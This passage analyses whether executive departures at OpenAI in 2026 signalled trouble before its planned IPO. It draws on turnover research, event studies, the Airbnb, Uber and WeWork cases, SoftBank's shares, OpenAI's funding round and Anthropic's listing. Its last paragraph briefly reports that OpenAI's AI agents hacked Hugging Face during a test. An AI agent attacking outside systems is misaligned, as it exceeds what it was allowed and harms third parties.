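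Most of the 50 companies went public in the technology boom of 1998 to 2000, so the researchers repeated part of the study on all nonfinancial startups that listed in 2004. Again, few of the companies (7.5%) had changed their business, and only 49% of the VC-backed ones still had a founder as chief executive. The researchers also found more turnover at companies that had built up assets such as patents and equipment, which stay when people leave. OpenAI's models, brand and computing contracts are such assets, though the company still depends on its own researchers to produce the next models.

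Chief executives also often leave within several years of an IPO. *CEO turnover at dual class firms* (2026) compares VC-backed companies that gave founders extra-vote shares to similar companies with one class of share. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after the IPO at companies with extra-vote shares and 4.4 years at the others. The difference came from takeovers, which were more common at companies with one class of share. It was no longer significant when exits caused by takeovers were excluded.

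### Whether replacing leaders helps

Simply comparing companies that replaced their leaders with companies that did not is misleading, since investors often replace founders because a startup is already struggling. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 VC-backed startups, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, the startups that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold.

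Ewens and Marx studied founder replacement using changes in state law on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to join a rival. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. That changed how many experienced executives a startup could hire, for reasons unrelated to the startup's own health. Where states strengthened the agreements, startups replaced fewer founders.

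The method divides the change in the success rate by the change in the replacement rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter law cuts the share of startups replacing a founder from 15% to 12%, and the share reaching a good IPO or sale from 10% to 9.7%. If the law affected success only by preventing replacements, the 3-point drop in replacements caused the 0.3-point drop in success. Each replacement would therefore have raised a startup's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

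With this method, the result reversed, and replacing founders made an IPO or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit was larger for top jobs, and larger still when the replaced founder left the startup completely. The main weakness is the assumption about the law, because stricter agreements also make it harder to hire engineers and easier to keep them, and either could affect success directly. The result also applies mainly to startups that would have replaced a founder if a suitable outsider had been available, not to every company that changes leaders.

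Chahine and Zhang's *Change gears before speeding up* (2020) examines 1,156 IPOs of VC-backed companies in the United States. It finds that companies were more likely to change chief executive before the IPO if the original one had little experience or ability when the company first received VC money. Rice University's *Changing CEO before IPO may raise valuation* (2020) reports that such a change could raise the company's valuation and improve its performance. The researchers' explanation is that running a public company is more complex than running a startup and needs a broader range of skills.

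Dresser's replacement fits this research only partly. OpenAI hired Dali Rajic, who had helped prepare a software company for an IPO, and the gains in these studies came from that kind of experience. But they came when experienced managers replaced founders or other inexperienced leaders, and Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, was neither. None of the studies measured what happens when a company replaces one experienced outsider with another after eight months.

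Leadership changes after a listing look more harmful than changes before it. Li's 2005 doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, *A power model of management team restructuring and executive exit*, found that companies that rebuilt their management before an IPO had higher pre-money valuations at the IPO and fewer executive exits afterwards. After the IPO, return on assets fell when general managers left, and shareholders earned less when finance executives left. If that pattern holds for OpenAI, August 2026 was a better time to change revenue chiefs than the year after the listing would be.

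Other research finds that losing people unexpectedly harms a company. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, by Becker and Hvide, examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, because a death is rarely caused by how the business is doing. Growth and profits suffered for years, and at the larger startups the deaths reduced sales by about 60% on average. The harm seemed to come from losing the particular person rather than from the disruption of a handover.

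*Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that ordinary departures did harm too. A British policy to support businesses in certain areas gave some managers better opportunities elsewhere, and young companies that lost senior managers as a result did worse. *Turnover at the Top*, a study of whole management teams, also reports that departures hurt later performance. The damage was smaller in fast-growing markets and modestly smaller where executives had served longer on average. OpenAI's market was growing fast, but its executives had not served long.

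These results are compatible with the gains that Ewens and Marx found. A company that chooses to replace someone can choose the timing and find a better successor, while a company that loses someone to death or a rival must take whoever is available. OpenAI probably chose to replace Dresser. Simo's illness was closer to a sudden loss, but others did her job for three months before she stepped down.

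### Whether exits reveal hidden trouble

The best evidence that departures can be a warning concerns independent directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, estimated how likely each director was to leave, based on factors such as age, meeting attendance and appointments to other boards. One of their measures counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75%. The sample covered 16,497 directors at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010, according to CFA Institute (2017).

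In the year after a surprise departure, companies were more likely to correct their published accounts, face a securities fraud lawsuit or make a poor acquisition. Their profits and share prices also did worse. None of these events became more likely after departures the model had predicted.

The directors might have caused the trouble by leaving, or they might have left because they saw it coming. Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who died, since those directors did not leave because they foresaw trouble. Companies did not do worse after those deaths, which suggests that the directors who chose to leave had foreseen the trouble. Few directors die in office, though, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

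This research gives McCormick's view some support, especially since clusters of surprise departures, though infrequent, can precede worsening performance, according to CFA Institute's summary. But independent directors are in a very different position from executives. They usually lose little money by leaving and can lose their reputations by staying. The researchers expect insiders on a board to work especially hard when a company is in trouble. An executive with unvested shares has similar reasons to stay, and may have helped create the problem.

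Some research finds that executives below the chief executive leave after trouble that investors can already see. Xu collected data on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large and smaller listed companies, and found that more executives left after poor stock returns. This fits the idea that a chief executive under pressure dismisses subordinates. The University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* describes research that traces exits to disruptive events affecting particular executives and finds that pay level helps determine who leaves. Neither finding gives investors a reason to treat an unexplained exit as a warning of bad news.

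Share prices offer another way to look for hidden information. An event study measures how far a price moved on some news beyond what the wider market explains. In the usual version, a researcher estimates from earlier trading how a share normally moves with the market and then subtracts that from its actual return:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 falls 3% in a week when the market falls 1%. The market's fall accounts for 1.5 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is −1.5%.

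Sim (2023), in *Are CFOs (Chief Financial Officers) Valuable or Powerful?*, applied this method to 241 changes of finance chief at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between 2010 and 2019. Sim estimated each share's normal behavior over 255 trading days and then measured abnormal returns over five or seven days around the announcement. The result depended on whether the company had a permanent successor:

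| What the company announced | Number of cases | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| No successor | 65 | −1.10% |
| Interim successor | 51 | −1.84% |
| Permanent successor from inside | 84 | Not significant |
| Permanent successor from outside | 41 | Not significant |

Investors therefore seem to mind not knowing who comes next more than the departure itself. OpenAI named Rajic when it announced Dresser's exit, so this case would belong in the last row of the table, if the findings apply to revenue chiefs at all.

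The result was not significant, but a real fall of 1% could have gone unnoticed. If company news unrelated to the finance chief moves a typical share by about 4% over the period, the average across 41 cases has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Sim also started with 728 announcements and excluded those that came within six days of other major news, such as a merger, along with some that lacked data. OpenAI had so much other news in August 2026 that Sim might well have excluded Dresser's exit too.

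John's *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* finds that share prices tend to fall when a board forces out a chief executive, particularly if insiders know much more than investors, and barely move when a chief executive leaves voluntarily. In companies where insiders have that advantage, boards often describe a forced exit as voluntary, and the price falls less. OpenAI's insiders had that advantage in August because its accounts were still confidential, and the company probably forced Dresser out and described the exit as voluntary.

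A dismissal can still tell investors something. If OpenAI pushed Dresser out, the decision may have reflected Brockman's doubts about the company's sales. Investors would then want to know what was wrong with the sales operation when its revenue was growing so fast.

*The Wealth Effects of Non-Senior Management Departures from Investment Banks* reports negative abnormal returns when multiple managers left, which is consistent with investors treating the exits as bad news about the bank's prospects. Investment banks, like AI companies, depend heavily on their staff. But bankers who leave together often take clients with them, so a lower share price can reflect lost business rather than a hidden problem.

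### Companies missing from the evidence

Much of this research covers only companies that went public, which can make turnover look safer than it is. Kaplan and colleagues describe an extreme possibility in which every failed startup changes its managers but only half of the successful ones do. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 startups go public. A researcher who studies only those 100 finds that half changed managers and concludes that turnover did no harm. But among all 1,000, only 50 of the 950 startups that changed managers went public, about 5%, compared with all 50 of those that kept their managers.

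In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen (2021) found that among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced a founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster. Looking only at the survivors would make replacing founders seem beneficial. Chen argues that companies replace founders partly because a founder's ability does not match the quality of the business. In this account, abler managers replace weak founders at good companies, and less able managers replace strong founders at poor ones, so replacements are more likely at both the best and the worst companies.

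Acquisitions cause a similar gap. When a larger company buys a startup just before its planned IPO, as Cisco did with Rajic's former employer AppDynamics, the startup is missing from a sample of listings even though its owners did well. Companies that quietly withdraw a confidential draft filing are also missing.

Well-remembered examples are biased in the opposite direction from most of these samples, because people remember a failed listing that made headlines, along with any executives who left beforehand, and forget the companies where executives left and nothing much happened. The histories of Airbnb, Uber and WeWork can show whether the exits or the trouble came first, but not how often exits come before a bad listing, because all three companies are famous.

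### Airbnb, 2018 to 2020

Airbnb announced on February 1, 2018, that its chief financial officer, Laurence Tosi, was leaving. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, said the same day that the company would not go public in 2018, and he promoted Belinda Johnson to chief operating officer. Tosi had joined from Blackstone in 2015, and many people had expected him to lead the IPO. News reports described disagreements between him and Chesky.

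Airbnb had only an interim head of finance until it hired Dave Stephenson from Amazon that November. Sim's results suggest that investors like this kind of finance exit least. Airbnb lost $674 million in 2019, compared with $17 million in 2018, so an investor who took Tosi's exit as a sign of worse results would have been right about the next year. Much of the loss came from Chesky and his colleagues' decision to spend more, and no evidence has emerged that Tosi left because he foresaw it.

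Johnson also stepped down in March 2020, as the pandemic was stopping travel. Airbnb dismissed about a quarter of its staff in May. It went public on December 10 at $68 a share, and the price more than doubled to $144.71 on the first day. The company was then worth over $86 billion, compared with $31 billion in its 2017 funding round.

Tosi's exit may have contributed to the delay, but it did not cause the company's worst trouble, which came from a pandemic nobody could have predicted in 2018. The outcome does not prove the exit was harmless, because technology shares were soaring in late 2020 and an Airbnb that had listed two years earlier might have entered the pandemic with more cash. The closest parallel at OpenAI would be losing Sarah Friar, not Denise Dresser.

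### Uber, 2017 to 2019

Uber's executive departures in 2017 followed public allegations of misconduct. In February, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the ride-hailing company and of managers who ignored her complaints. Jeff Jones, Uber's president, resigned in March after about six months, saying the company's approach to leadership was inconsistent with his beliefs. Its head of finance and its senior business executive also left that spring or announced that they would. In June, major investors forced out Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive.

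An investor who suspected that Uber was hiding more bad news when Jones resigned would have been right. In November 2017, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, revealed that hackers had stolen data on 57 million people a year earlier and that the company had paid them to keep quiet. Nothing suggests that Jones knew about the theft when he resigned. His exit was still informative because he gave a reason that reflected badly on the company. None of the executives who left OpenAI in August gave such a reason.

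Removing Kalanick was part of fixing Uber. Khosrowshahi settled a major lawsuit, changed the board's voting rules and in 2018 hired Nelson Chai as chief financial officer, filling a post that had been empty since 2015. Uber listed on May 10, 2019, at $45 a share, which valued the company at about $82 billion. The shares fell nearly 8% on the first day.

Uber investors' returns at the IPO depended on when they had bought. Those who paid $48.77 a share in the funding rounds before the scandals were down about 8% at the IPO price. SoftBank, which bought from existing shareholders at about $33 in January 2018, after the upheaval, was up 36%. A buyer who got a discount for the uncertainty could still make a large gain despite the change of leaders. But Uber's business also grew quickly over those years, so the gain doesn't show how much Khosrowshahi contributed.

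Uber changed its leaders again in June 2019, within a month of listing. Its chief operating officer and marketing chief left as Khosrowshahi took direct charge of the main businesses. Brockman's larger role at OpenAI is closer to that change than to the 2017 crisis, although OpenAI made its change before its IPO.

### WeWork, 2019

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, failed to list in 2019 because of what investors read in its prospectus. SoftBank had valued the company at $47 billion that January. The prospectus, which WeWork published on August 14, showed that the company had lost about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, and that Adam Neumann, the co-founder and chief executive, controlled most of the votes and had leased the company buildings that he partly owned.

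Within weeks, bankers were discussing a valuation below $20 billion for WeWork. The company postponed the offering in mid-September, Neumann resigned as chief executive on September 24, and WeWork withdrew its registration on September 30. In October, SoftBank rescued the company in a deal that valued it at about $8 billion.

Neumann's resignation, the most famous exit, therefore came after the price had collapsed, too late to warn investors. A better warning had come in July, when The Wall Street Journal reported that he had already taken more than $700 million out of the company through share sales and loans. He could reduce his own risk without giving up his job, so sales by people who stay may deserve more attention than resignations.

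WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, although investors had expected new management to repair it and for a while it seemed to. Under Sandeep Mathrani, an experienced property executive, the company had cut costs and gone public in October 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of about $9 billion. Better managers could not rescue a business with long leases and too few tenants, as Kaplan and his colleagues might have expected.

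Mathrani's own departure was closer to a useful signal. He announced it in May 2023, three months before WeWork warned that it might not survive. But the shares were already trading for less than a dollar, so investors could tell that the company was in difficulty without his resignation.

### How far the findings apply to OpenAI

The median company in Kaplan's sample was worth $233 million at its IPO and had 129 employees. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is about 3,600 times as high, and Dresser's sales organization alone employed about nine times as many people. Losing one of five top managers at a company of 129 can leave nobody who knows how to do the job, but OpenAI had deputies for most of its executives and could afford to hire almost any successor.

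No sample contains many companies that are even a modest fraction of OpenAI's size. Ewens and Marx cite a count of over 22,000 VC-funded startups, of which 0.39%, or fewer than 100, were sold or listed for $500 million or more. A finding that holds on average for the rest could easily be wrong for the few that grow very large.

The research on small startups probably applies better to Altman and Brockman than to the people who left. Becker and Hvide measured the effect of losing founders whose businesses depended on them personally, and Brockman had come to oversee perhaps half of OpenAI. If he left, sales would still be unlikely to fall by the 60% they found, because customers would continue to use ChatGPT. His departure would more likely slow decisions or cause disputes among the people who report to him.

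Studies of large listed companies offer a closer comparison for the commercial and data center chiefs, because those companies are nearer to OpenAI in size. But the typical S&P 500 company is older and grows more slowly than OpenAI, and investors can check its accounts every quarter. OpenAI's secrecy in August made it more likely that its executives knew something investors did not, although close press coverage had already made some of its problems public.

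The average fall Sim found after companies appointed an interim finance chief was a small percentage, but it would be nearly $16 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. That figure might be a sensible starting point if Friar left without a permanent successor, but it would be a poor estimate for Dresser, who held a different job and whose replacement OpenAI had already hired.

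## What investors paid after the departures

Between August and December 2026, some investors bought OpenAI shares and others refused to. Their decisions are direct evidence about OpenAI, while research on other companies can suggest how investors might react when executives leave. The decisions also deserve more weight than the comments people made that summer, because an investor who misjudges the exits either overpays or misses a gain, while McCormick lost nothing by calling them a red flag. But a price reflects everything a buyer thinks about a company, so it is hard to tell how much any one event contributed.

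OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody can compare their price before and after Dresser's exit became public. Analysts can instead look at private funding rounds, the resale market for private shares, and the share prices of listed companies that own part of OpenAI.

Resale prices may not reliably show how investors reacted to the departures. Owners of private shares can sometimes sell them through brokers or online marketplaces within days of some news, but a private company can usually block a transfer. Many buyers therefore get a stake in a fund that holds the shares, and pay fees on top. Trades are rare, and advertised prices are only what sellers hope to get. If one trade in late August came in 5% below the last, the reason might be a higher fee or a seller in a hurry rather than the departures.

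### SoftBank's share price

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). Its shares trade every working day in Tokyo and respond to news about OpenAI. They fell in June when reports of a later OpenAI IPO appeared. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* describes a similar fall in the spring across companies tied to OpenAI, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users.

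An event study of the August exits would first have to identify the right trading days. Lightcap announced his departure on August 11, US time. *상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각* (설, 2026) had reported it in South Korea by 6:33 the next morning, before the Tokyo market opened, so SoftBank's shares could first react on August 12. The days to examine for Dresser and Malone are August 14 and August 25, respectively.

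Even careful measurement on those days would reveal little, because any plausible effect is small compared with SoftBank's usual swings. SoftBank's market value on August 7 was 30.9 trillion yen, or very roughly $200 billion, according to 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026). Its 13% stake in OpenAI was worth about $111 billion at the March valuation. If the exits reduced OpenAI's value by 1.6%, as in the milder of the earlier examples, the stake would lose about $1.8 billion, or 0.9% of SoftBank's market value.

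If other news typically moves SoftBank's shares by 3% a day relative to the market, the margin of error over two days is about 8 percentage points either way. The departures would have had to cut OpenAI's value by roughly 15%, or nearly $130 billion, before the resulting drop in SoftBank's shares could be distinguished from the effect of other news.

SoftBank also had other news that month. On August 7, four days before Lightcap's announcement, its shares fell more than 6% at one point. 证券时报 attributes the fall to an 18% drop in quarterly profit and to talk that OpenAI would list later. The shares were already down more than 37% from their high for the year. Around August 26, just after Malone's exit became public, SoftBank was considering a bond of up to $20 billion to fund its OpenAI investment, according to *KI-Wette wird teurer* (2026), a German report that called the plan a warning sign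 for shareholders. Investors who sold SoftBank shares that week could easily have been worried about its debts.

The larger falls came later, on days when technology shares in general were falling. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on September 14 (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*) and by as much as 16.58% on November 20.

Lenders had also been nervous about SoftBank before the departures. By early August, insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $3.50 a year, the highest rate for any Japanese company. SoftBank nevertheless signed a two-year, $10 billion loan on August 5, secured on its OpenAI shares. If those shares lose much of their value, it must put up more collateral or repay early. After the exits, SoftBank asked for $10 billion in the September loan that Stanciuc describes, and lenders provided $11.87 billion. This is mild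 evidence that the exits had not alarmed them. But lenders earn only interest, so they care much more about whether SoftBank can repay them than about whether OpenAI is worth $800 billion or $900 billion.

### The funding round, September to December

The best evidence of what investors would pay comes from the funding round OpenAI began in September, when all the August exits were public. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), six people who knew of the plan told the Financial Times that OpenAI first wanted $30 billion from investors who would value the company at $1.4 trillion or more. Two investors cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the starting valuation at $1.5 trillion.

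| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion or more |
| Late October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| November 6 | $11 billion raised | $1.25 trillion |
| December 1 | Up to $20 billion sought in total | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI seems to have lowered its valuation before it reduced the amount it wanted to raise. On October 25 it was still seeking up to $30 billion from Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors in the United Arab Emirates, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Dina's sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the IPO, which suggests that OpenAI did not urgently need the money, though later reports make that harder to believe.

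SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in the first $11 billion, Reuters reported. CNBC put the total at $15 billion the following week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on December 1. By then OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to commit. A financial adviser told the newspaper that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors and that none of the adviser's wealthy clients wanted to take part.

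According to *Coup de froid pour OpenAI* (Guyot, 2026), OpenAI had been courting such people since at least the start of November. In March, by contrast, individuals had invested more than $3 billion through banks.

Faisal also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had pushed its IPO to the first half of 2027. Friar had already pointed to 2027 in August, so the change mostly narrowed the expected date, though it also ended the chance of a listing in 2026.

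OpenAI chose the price in this round and then looked for buyers. The $1.25 trillion valuation therefore shows what the most willing investors would pay, not the price at which OpenAI could have sold the full $20 billion. On a stock exchange, the price would have fallen until enough buyers appeared. Investors in this round bought less than 1% of the company for $11 billion, whereas the March investors committed to about 14%.

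SoftBank also had good reason to support a high price even if it had doubts about the company. Raising OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion adds about $52 billion to the paper value of a 13% stake and makes SoftBank's lenders less likely to demand more collateral. The decision of a new investor with no OpenAI shares would be better evidence of confidence, and the adviser's clients, who may well have owned none, did not buy.

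Investors paid some of the money OpenAI received that autumn at a price they had accepted in March, so those payments don't show how they reacted to the departures. The Information reported in March that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, and that SoftBank would pay its $30 billion in three installments by October.

### What a 47% rise means

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 47% above the $852 billion valuation in March. It is 11% below the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI first sought, or 17% below the $1.5 trillion that Reuters reported.

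The first comparison depends on whether $1.25 trillion is a pre-money or post-money figure, which neither Reuters nor Bloomberg specified in its November report. If it is pre-money, the share price rose about 47%, ignoring small changes in the number of shares. If it is post-money and OpenAI sells the full $20 billion in shares, the pre-money valuation is $1.23 trillion and the rise is 44%. Starting from March's pre-money valuation instead would give a misleading rise of 71%.

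Employees who sold $7 billion of shares in August at the March price missed this rise, which would have been worth about $3.3 billion to them on paper.

The $1.25 trillion valuation may overstate OpenAI's worth, though. Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold at a low price. The valuation is the price of those shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including ordinary shares that lack this protection. OpenAI has not published the terms of this round, so an ordinary share could be worth noticeably less than the valuation implies.

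In April, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that justifying the March price required assuming an IPO valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). By October, OpenAI was asking private investors to buy at a slightly higher valuation than that before the IPO. If the company listed at $1.2 trillion, the March buyers would gain about 40%, while someone who bought in November would lose money. Investors would have had this strong reason to hesitate even if every executive had stayed.

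### The reasons investors gave

Investors told the Financial Times that they were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending cash, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that they also thought the valuation was too high. One investor who owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Another, speaking of the whole industry, complained that the "air has come out of the bubble". Landymore's article does not mention the departures.

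That counts against the exits being a main reason for the weak demand, but it doesn't show that nobody cared about them. Investors under pressure to buy may have blamed the price because doing so gives less offense than criticizing management. Complaints about opaque finances could also partly reflect doubts about leadership, because investors who trust a company's managers can accept less information.

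One grievance did concern management directly. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Mills's September report that revenue was approaching $70 billion was therefore far too high at the time. Annualized revenue was still nearly 40% above the July estimate of $36 billion, so sales kept growing quickly after Dresser left, but much less than investors had believed when OpenAI began asking for $1.4 trillion.

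OpenAI lowered its valuation by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after lowering its annualized revenue figure by 29%, from $70 billion to $50 billion. Investors were therefore paying 25 times revenue, compared with 20 times in the original offer.

Nothing published connects the departures to the error, though Dujmovic had warned in the summer that rebuilding the sales organization might make forecasts less reliable, and Rajic had been in his job for only a few weeks when OpenAI gave the higher number. Friar, who had run OpenAI's finances throughout, is a more obvious person to ask about the error. It is unlikely that Lightcap, Dresser or Malone left because they knew about it, since OpenAI gave investors the higher number only after all three exits were public.

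### Growth and losses compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI's business did better in the months after the exits than in the months before. Quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, up almost 50% from the second and nearly triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The story attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents that automate work for customers. Brockman said revenue from businesses had doubled during the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

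OpenAI's losses grew too, though more slowly than its sales. Excluding share-based pay, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $1.50 in the second. The table compares its results with Anthropic's, using figures from 金融界 and from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's adjusted profit is calculated from its reported margin of 15%.

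| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Growth in the quarter before that | 18% | 144% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result including share-based pay | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |

OpenAI's operating result was about $13 billion worse than Anthropic's in a single quarter, whether or not share-based pay is included. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, stresses that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's. That ratio is correct but less informative than the dollar difference, because Anthropic was so close to breaking even that a slightly smaller Anthropic loss would have doubled the ratio.

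The revenue comparison is less reliable because the companies count some sales differently. If a business pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider that keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, which would be $70 in this example, and the profit is the same under both methods.

Dresser had criticized this practice in April, telling OpenAI's staff that Anthropic overstated its revenue "by roughly $8 billion". A person close to Anthropic replied in The Irish Times that the company was the seller in these deals and the cloud providers were only its distributors. If Dresser was right and meant an annualized figure, Anthropic was overstating its revenue by about $2 billion a quarter at that time. Subtracting that amount would narrow the third-quarter gap of $7 billion but not close it.

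Pejic blames OpenAI's position on its earlier focus on consumers. He cites a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic has 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, close to double OpenAI's share. Menlo has a stake in the result as a major investor in Anthropic, and Pejic notes that its estimate misses much of what Google sells as part of larger packages. But if Anthropic's lead was even roughly that large, it had built up over much longer than the eight months Dresser was in charge of sales.

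### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public while OpenAI was still looking for money. According to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The offering grew from 825 million shares to 980 million. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest. A private sale of shares brought the total to $107 billion.

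Ortutay treats the price as a sign of enthusiasm, while most accounts of OpenAI's troubles describe it as a disappointment because investors had earlier expected about $2 trillion. The two views are compatible because Anthropic set its range after that expectation had faded. Reuters reported on November 7 that sentiment towards AI companies had cooled over the previous month. Investors were worried about an AI bubble, tighter regulation under the incoming Democratic Congress and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

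This gives a rough way to separate OpenAI's problems from the market's. Anthropic's expected valuation fell by 25%, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI's target fell by 11% or 17%, depending on the starting figure. Dresser's departure is unlikely to have lowered Anthropic's value, so an industry-wide decline could account for all of OpenAI's smaller cut. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figures are expectations for an IPO and OpenAI's are asking prices. OpenAI also failed to find enough buyers at its lower price, whereas Anthropic sold more shares than planned at the top of the market's revised expectations.

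Anthropic gave investors a reference price and an alternative to OpenAI. A fund that wanted to invest in an AI developer could now choose Anthropic, which had public, audited accounts and shares that the fund could sell the next day. OpenAI was offering shares that investors might have to hold for many months, and they found its accounts hard to read.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They then fell to about $82, slightly below the offer price, before passing $110 on December 1. At $110, Anthropic was worth almost exactly the $2 trillion that investors had originally hoped for. That same day, the Financial Times described Anthropic's low valuation as a burden for OpenAI.

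Pejic thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", able to go public only at a lower valuation than in its latest private round. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives annual sales of about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was worth 22 times sales at its offer price. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, barely more than in March. At $110 a share, Anthropic's multiple is 29, which would make OpenAI worth about $1.17 trillion. OpenAI's faster recent growth and stricter way of counting revenue might justify a higher multiple, but its losses might justify a lower one.

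The trap is therefore real if AI shares return to their mid-November level, but much less obvious at December prices. The Financial Times similarly judged it "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

### How large an effect the prices allow

Investors who knew about every August exit still valued OpenAI 47% higher than investors had in March. That valuation is hard to reconcile with the most alarming reading of the departures. If the exits had reduced OpenAI's value by 30%, the company would have been worth about $1.79 trillion without them, well above the November market valuation of its larger rival, which had far smaller losses.

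A smaller effect is quite possible. If the exits had lowered the valuation by 10%, the figure Dujmovic chose as an illustration, OpenAI would otherwise have been worth $1.39 trillion, almost exactly the $1.4 trillion it first sought. Arithmetically, the whole cut could therefore be a discount for lost executives. An effect of 1% or 2% would be undetectable in a valuation that OpenAI and its investors negotiated in steps of $50 billion or more.

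The order of events makes a 10% discount for the departures unlikely, though not impossible. OpenAI asked for at least $1.4 trillion in September, when the departures were already known, and reduced its price in October. In between, it lowered its revenue figure by $20 billion and investors became less enthusiastic about the whole industry. The August departures are a poor explanation for a price change two months later. But $1.4 trillion was OpenAI's asking price, and some investors may never have been willing to pay it, partly because of who had left.

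It isn't possible to isolate how the departures of Lightcap, Dresser and Malone affected OpenAI's value in November, because too much else changed after March. OpenAI released new models and expanded its sales to businesses, which raised its value. Its losses also widened, and its AI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July, which probably lowered its value. It isn't even clear that the departures lowered the price investors would pay, because an investor who believed Brockman was replacing weak managers might have paid slightly more.
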